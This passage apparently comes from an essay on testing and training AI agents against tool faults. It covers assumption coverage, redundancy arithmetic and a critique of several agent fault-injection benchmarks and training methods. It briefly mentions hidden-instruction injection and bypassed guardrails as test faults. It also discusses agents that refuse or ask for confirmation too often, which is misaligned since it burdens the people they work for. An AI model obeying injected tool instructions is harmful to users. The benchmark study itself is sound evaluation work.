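In the aircraft and railway systems that first used design diversity, the main cost was writing the program several times. An agent's builder can usually find a second source ready-made, but using it means extra calls, longer waits and time spent on disagreements. The benefit depends mostly on how many mistakes the two sources share.

Suppose the workshop makes 1,000 purchases and each of two sources gives a wrong price 2 per cent of the time. As in the acceptance test example, a wrong price that gets through costs 44 euros, and each disagreement the manager resolves costs 5 euros. Suppose also that when both sources make unrelated mistakes, their wrong prices match one time in ten.

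| | Wrong prices caught (of 20) | Disagreements | Net saving | Chance that an agreed price is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources use the same data | 0 | 0 | 0 euros | 2% |
| Half of each source's errors come from shared data | 10 | 20 | 340 euros | 1% |
| The sources' errors are independent | 20 | 40 | 680 euros | 0.004% |

An independent second source would be worth up to 68 cents per purchase, and one that shares half its errors with the first would be worth up to 34 cents. If both sources use the same data, even a free second source is a waste of time, and it may do harm if the manager takes their agreement as confirmation. The same calculation supports using a second source for purchases but perhaps not for casual questions. If a wrong price cost only 5 euros, the independent source would save 100 euros but cost 200 euros in the manager's time.

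Other safeguards may be a better use of the same effort. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. The workshop may similarly gain more from asking the price tool's maker whether prices include tax than from adding another tool with an equally vague description.

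Agreement between sources is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the sources would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer. The number of sources alone is a poor measure of this. Agreement also doesn't show that the agent asked the right question. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two sources give conflicting answers to the same question about the same moment, at least one is wrong.

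## Choosing a fault model for testing or training an agent

Acceptance tests and second sources protect an agent against only some failures. To find out how well they work, a builder has to cause tool failures on purpose, but can't cause every possible one. The list of injected faults is therefore a fault model, and the test results are useful only to the extent that the list matches the failures the agent will meet in use.

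### Assumption coverage

Powell proposed a measure of this match in 1992. Suppose a designer has shown that a system works under an assumption X, such as "processors fail only by crashing". The assumption coverage is the probability that X holds for the real system, and it enters the calculation like this:

P(correct) = P(correct, given X) × P(X) + ε

The remainder, ε, is the probability that X does not hold but the system behaves correctly anyway. Correct behavior in that case would be luck, since nobody designed for it. Powell therefore treats the coverage as an upper limit on the dependability a designer can claim.

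The same arithmetic applies to an agent. Suppose it completes its task in 95 per cent of runs with injected faults, and these faults represent 80 per cent of those it will meet. The test then assures success in only 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 per cent of cases with a fault. If the agent also handles all the other faults, it succeeds in 96 per cent of cases. If it handles half of them, it succeeds in 86 per cent. We can't tell from the test which figure is closest.

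If the fault list covers 80 per cent of what the agent will meet, even a perfect score assures only 80 per cent success, so the builder may gain more by extending the list than by raising the score. If the builder adds faults that make up another 15 per cent and the agent handles 60 per cent of them, the assured success rate rises from 76 to 85 per cent, even though the agent's score on the longer list falls from 95 to about 89 per cent.

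The 80 per cent figure is the weak point because calculating it requires knowing how often each fault occurs in use, and the bug reports behind MCP-Injector's fault profile omit most failures that nobody noticed.

### Why the broadest assumption is not always the safest

Broadening an assumption never lowers its coverage. The assumption that processors may fail in any way has a coverage of 1, because it excludes nothing. But a system built on it needs more hardware. In Powell's comparison, it takes 3k + 1 units to tolerate k arbitrary failures, while k + 1 are enough for k crashes.

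Powell's example assumes that each unit fails on average once in five years and that a mission lasts ten hours. With a crash-tolerant design, the mission is lost when more than k units crash or as soon as any unit fails in another way. With an arbitrary-fault-tolerant design, it is lost only when more than k units fail. The table gives the missions lost per billion, calculated from his model for three different shares of crashes among all failures.

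| Design | Units | 99% crashes | 99.99% crashes | 99.9999% crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redundancy | 1 | 228,000 | 228,000 | 228,000 |
| Tolerates one crash | 2 | 4,600 | 98 | 53 |
| Tolerates one arbitrary failure | 4 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| Tolerates two crashes | 3 | 6,800 | 68 | 0.7 |
| Tolerates two arbitrary failures | 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If 99 per cent of failures are crashes, four units that tolerate one arbitrary failure are about 15 times as reliable as two units that tolerate one crash. Once crashes exceed about 99.94 per cent, the two units are more reliable, because the failure of any pair of units defeats either design and four units contain six pairs instead of one. Powell therefore concludes that permissive models bring higher coverage but "not necessarily higher dependability".

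The table also shows that redundancy based on a poor assumption can do harm. At 99 per cent, three crash-tolerant units do worse than two, because the third adds another chance of a failure that the design does not tolerate. If fewer than half of all failures were crashes, even two units would do worse than one.

The main drawback of assuming a broad range of faults is that the agent makes more checks, asks more questions and refuses more often. An agent that treats every price as possibly false could ask the manager to confirm each one, but this could take the manager as much work as doing the purchasing. If every source may return anything, the agent cannot guarantee the right purchase, whatever it does.

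A system can need fewer parts or checks if its designers make a narrow assumption about faults true. Powell describes GUARDS, a computer architecture for space, railways and nuclear propulsion, which uses four units if they can fail arbitrarily but only two if each checks itself and stops when it finds an error. The workshop could have its price tool return an error for any saved price older than a day. The assumption that the tool reports its own failures would then hold more often, and the agent would need fewer checks of its own.

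### Three published fault sets

Gupta, AgentCheck, and Zhang and colleagues each list faults for agents, but they use them to measure different things.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) measured whether agents complete everyday tasks when tools fail. The tasks involve scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks the final state of the simulated service, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed flight. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were each tested on 20 tasks with two agent designs, for 1,280 runs in total. In runs with faults, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors, while one that reflects on its failures before retrying recovered from 35 of 52.

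Agents completed 98.75 per cent of runs with timeouts, 97.5 per cent with partial responses and 93.75 per cent with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but each figure comes from 80 runs, and the four-run difference between the best and worst results could easily be chance. Rewording the instructions lowered success more clearly, from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent for Gemini.

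The published list has eight fault types, but the experiments used a profile with only five of them. Connection resets, permanent rate limits and empty responses belong to profiles that Gupta defined but did not run. Stale data was in the profile used, but has no separate result.

*AgentCheck* is a tool that developers can run on their own agents. It records a normal run, including every tool reply, then repeats the task with the recorded replies, changing exactly one. The developer can then add a fix and run the same fault again. Its 120 scenarios cover twelve faults, with ten examples of each. The table totals the results for five configurations, which used four models.

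| Group of faults | Examples | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout, server error, permission denied, renamed field | 184 of 200 |
| Data quality | Stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty result | 95 of 200 |
| Security | Hidden instruction, false claim | 184 of 200 |

The best configuration, DeepSeek, passed 105 of the 120 scenarios, and the worst passed 77. Such totals depend heavily on the mixture of faults. DeepSeek passed 39 of 40 scenarios with execution faults and 29 of 40 with data faults. At these rates, it would pass 94 per cent of the time if 85 per cent of the faults in use were execution faults and the rest were data faults. With equal shares, it would pass 85 per cent of the time.

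In one scenario, the agent has to find India's current population, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure with its year. Three of the five configurations presented this figure as current. The workshop's outdated price would probably be harder to catch because it has no date. *AgentCheck* uses data-quality scenarios that its developers wrote themselves, and it recommends treating the findings as a hypothesis.

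In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify from a log what went wrong in a run. They injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications. The faults were injected into calls to tools, models and other agents, and into guardrails, the checks that block forbidden requests. They collected 250 logs with a fault and 25 without, then gave them to five models, which ranked the possible faults.

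The best model ranked the right fault first in 24.8 per cent of the faulty logs, compared with about 9 per cent for random guessing. Its top three included the right fault for 24 of 25 tool failures with an error message, but for only 4 of 25 corrupted outputs and 1 of 25 bypassed guardrails. Providing a log of a normal run of the same task helped with some faults, raising one model's recognition of oversized responses by 55 percentage points, but it lowered recognition of corrupted outputs by 5 to 15 points across the models tested.

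These results concern diagnosis after the event and don't show whether the agents recovered. They do imply that a builder who estimates the mixture of faults by having a model read the agent's logs will find most of the signaled failures and few of the wrong but valid outputs, and so will overestimate the assumption coverage of a list of error messages.

### What the fault sets leave out

The table compares the three sets using the viewpoints of Avižienis and colleagues, with persistence added.

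| | Gupta | *AgentCheck* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Timeouts, broken connections and refusals; partial, stale, empty or restructured content | Timeouts and refusals; stale, contradictory, irrelevant, empty or restructured content; hostile text | Errors and timeouts; late replies; corrupted or oversized content; loops, misdirected calls and bypassed guardrails |
| Detectability | 4 signaled, 4 unsignaled | 3 signaled, 9 unsignaled | 2 signaled, 8 unsignaled |
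| Consistency | Not varied | Two tools may contradict each other | Not varied |
| Persistence | Labelled as recoverable or not, but drawn anew for each call | One altered reply in each run | Not varied |

None of the sets includes **inconsistent failures**, in which a tool gives two callers different answers to the same question, although web-fetching tools with shared copies do this in practice. The contradictions in *AgentCheck* come from two different tools, so a single agent can see both answers.

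**Persistent and intermittent faults.** Gupta labels some faults as unrecoverable, but the published algorithm decides separately at each call whether to inject a fault, so an agent that gets stale data can get current data by calling again. *AgentCheck* has a similar problem. Automatic retries raised its weakest agent's result on permission errors to 10 out of 10, probably because the second call returned the normal reply, whereas a real refusal would have recurred. Retries also raised the agent's result on timeouts to 10 out of 10 but left its result on stale data at 3 out of 10.

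ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, combines signaled and unsignaled faults with temporary and permanent ones, and MCP-Injector adds intermittent faults. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), another test of agents with unreliable tools and users, lists intermittent faults and faults that only particular inputs trigger as future work. An example of the second kind is a price tool that fails only for items sold in packs of ten.

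Every set leaves out three wrong changes of state: an order tool confirms 40 filters but puts 400 in the basket, the tool forgets an open basket, or an order goes through although the agent receives an error. In Gupta's algorithm, an injected error message replaces the call, so the tool never acts and a retry is always safe. An agent could learn from such a test to repeat orders after every error. Li's LIMBO covers orders that go through despite an error, so it is a useful addition for any agent that buys or sends things.

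All of *AgentCheck*'s scored scenarios contain a fault, so an agent that doubted every reply could score well. Zhang and colleagues test for false alarms by including 25 logs without faults. Their smallest model recognised 1 of these as normal, and a larger one recognised 24.

*AgentCheck* injects one fault per run, but a task can contain several. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls per task and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a fault. About a third of tasks then contain a fault, and 18 per cent of those contain more than one. Single-fault tests would therefore cover at most 82 per cent of the tasks with faults, even if the list included every kind of fault. Coverage would be lower still when one cause, such as a supplier's outage, affects many calls.

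### Training on injected errors

A fault list can also provide training examples. For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) took records of agents using tools and injected errors based on an existing classification with seven categories. They had GPT-5 write a suitable recovery for each error, then trained four models on more than 50,000 of these records, giving extra weight to the passages in which the agent recovers.

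While the agent is working, PALADIN also uses a collection of more than 55 typical errors, each stored with a recovery. When the system detects an error, it finds the most similar example and carries out that recovery. For a server error, it repeats the request with growing pauses, and for an invalid key, it stops and reports the problem. The table gives the percentage of failures the agents recovered from.

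| Model | Untrained | Trained, without the collection | Trained, with the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

Training alone raised recovery by 27 to 38 percentage points, and the collection added another 15 to 31. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results according to guidelines on the expected recovery. The figures therefore partly measure how well the agents learned to do what GPT-5 grades as correct.

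Vuddanti and colleagues also claim that the agents can handle errors that are not in the collection. However, the recovery rates they report for these new errors match the main results to the first decimal place for all four models. This suggests that the text repeats the main results, so the claim needs better evidence.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) based the faults they used for training on observed ones. They found 24,510 errors among 177,700 tool replies from nine existing benchmarks and sorted them into eight families. They then injected such errors into 557 simulated environments, compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the lessons from these comparisons.

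Training made the model more robust to disturbed tools, but much of its gain came from being better at the tasks in general. On an airline, retail and telecoms benchmark with disturbed tools, the trained model scored 38.4 per cent and the original 14.1 per cent. With working tools, they scored 62.1 and 26.2 per cent. The trained model therefore kept 62 per cent of its normal score under disturbance, and the original kept 54 per cent. On a harder set of tasks, they kept 54 and 29 per cent.

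### Does training on error messages help with wrong values?

No published experiment seems to train an agent only on signaled faults and then test it separately on unsignaled ones. The main results of Vuddanti and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues don't separate the two kinds. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes another training method, which alters randomly chosen tool results and adjusts the difficulty as training proceeds, but it doesn't test this question separately either.

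Skill at recovering from error messages may not carry over to wrong values that look normal. PALADIN looks up a recovery only after it has detected an error, and a wrong price of 11.40 euros in the right format gives it no error to detect. Dong and colleagues built their eight families from replies they had identified as errors, so the families leave out wrong values that looked normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that agents already miss wrong values more often than error messages, and training on error messages alone could teach them that a reply without one is safe.

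However, an agent that has noticed a wrong price needs many of the same skills as one that has received an error. It has to find another source, avoid repeating an action and tell the user what it could not confirm. I suspect training on signaled faults improves these skills but does little to help an agent notice unsignaled ones.

Researchers could settle this by training one copy of a model on signaled faults, a second on unsignaled faults and a third on both, with the same number of examples for each copy. They would then test all three on both kinds of fault. They would also test them on normal replies, because a model trained on too many wrong values may start to reject correct ones.

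The mix of faults used for training need not match the one used for testing. Dong and colleagues weighted all eight error families equally in the first-stage training data so that it included enough examples of rare errors. A builder who wants to estimate how often the agent will succeed has to weight each fault by how often it occurs in use.

### A short list or a broad one

A short list of faults makes results easier to reproduce and score. *AgentCheck* changes one reply and keeps the others fixed, so a developer can trace a difference between two runs to the fault. When its developers repeated 36 scenarios with the same stored replies, each one passed or failed as before. A short list also allows more runs per fault. With 1,200 runs, twelve faults get 100 runs each, and a measured success rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 60 faults and 20 runs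 each, the margin is about 22 points.

But measuring a few faults precisely doesn't make up for low coverage. A builder could measure an agent's response to timeouts to within one percentage point and still not know how it handles outdated prices. Short fault lists also tend to favour faults that are easy to create and grade, such as error messages, and agents already handle those best. A builder may spend months improving retries without testing for more harmful failures.

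Every realistic fault added to the list raises the coverage in Powell's formula, which supports using a broad list, but some faults have no response that a test can fairly require. If the price tool wrongly returns 11.40 euros, no other source is available and nothing in the reply looks wrong, even a perfect agent will be misled. Marking it down would reward agents that distrust everything. The builder can still include the fault by changing what counts as success, so that the test covers the whole system instead of the model's ability to guess. For example, the test could require the order tool's spending limit to block the purchase.

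Breadth also depends on how much the faults overlap. If one list covers 50 per cent of the faults that occur in use, another covers 40 per cent, and 30 per cent are on both lists, together they cover only 60 per cent. Testing five similar kinds of server error may therefore add less coverage than testing one different fault, such as a tool returning an outdated price.

Most builders are probably better off starting with a short list of faults from different cells of the classification. The workshop's list could contain a temporary server error, a permanent refusal, a price that stays outdated, an order that succeeds but whose confirmation is lost, and a basket with the wrong quantity. It should also include normal runs to reveal false alarms. When the agent fails in use for a new reason, the builder can add that fault and keep the old ones so that later results remain comparable.

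The builder should also set some faults aside while improving the agent, and test the agent on them only at the end. Suppose the agent handles 30 per cent of them. If these faults resemble the 20 per cent missing from the list in the earlier example, the expected success rate is 76 + 0.3 × 20 = 82 per cent. That figure is less certain than the 76 per cent, because nobody can check how closely the reserved faults resemble faults nobody thought of.
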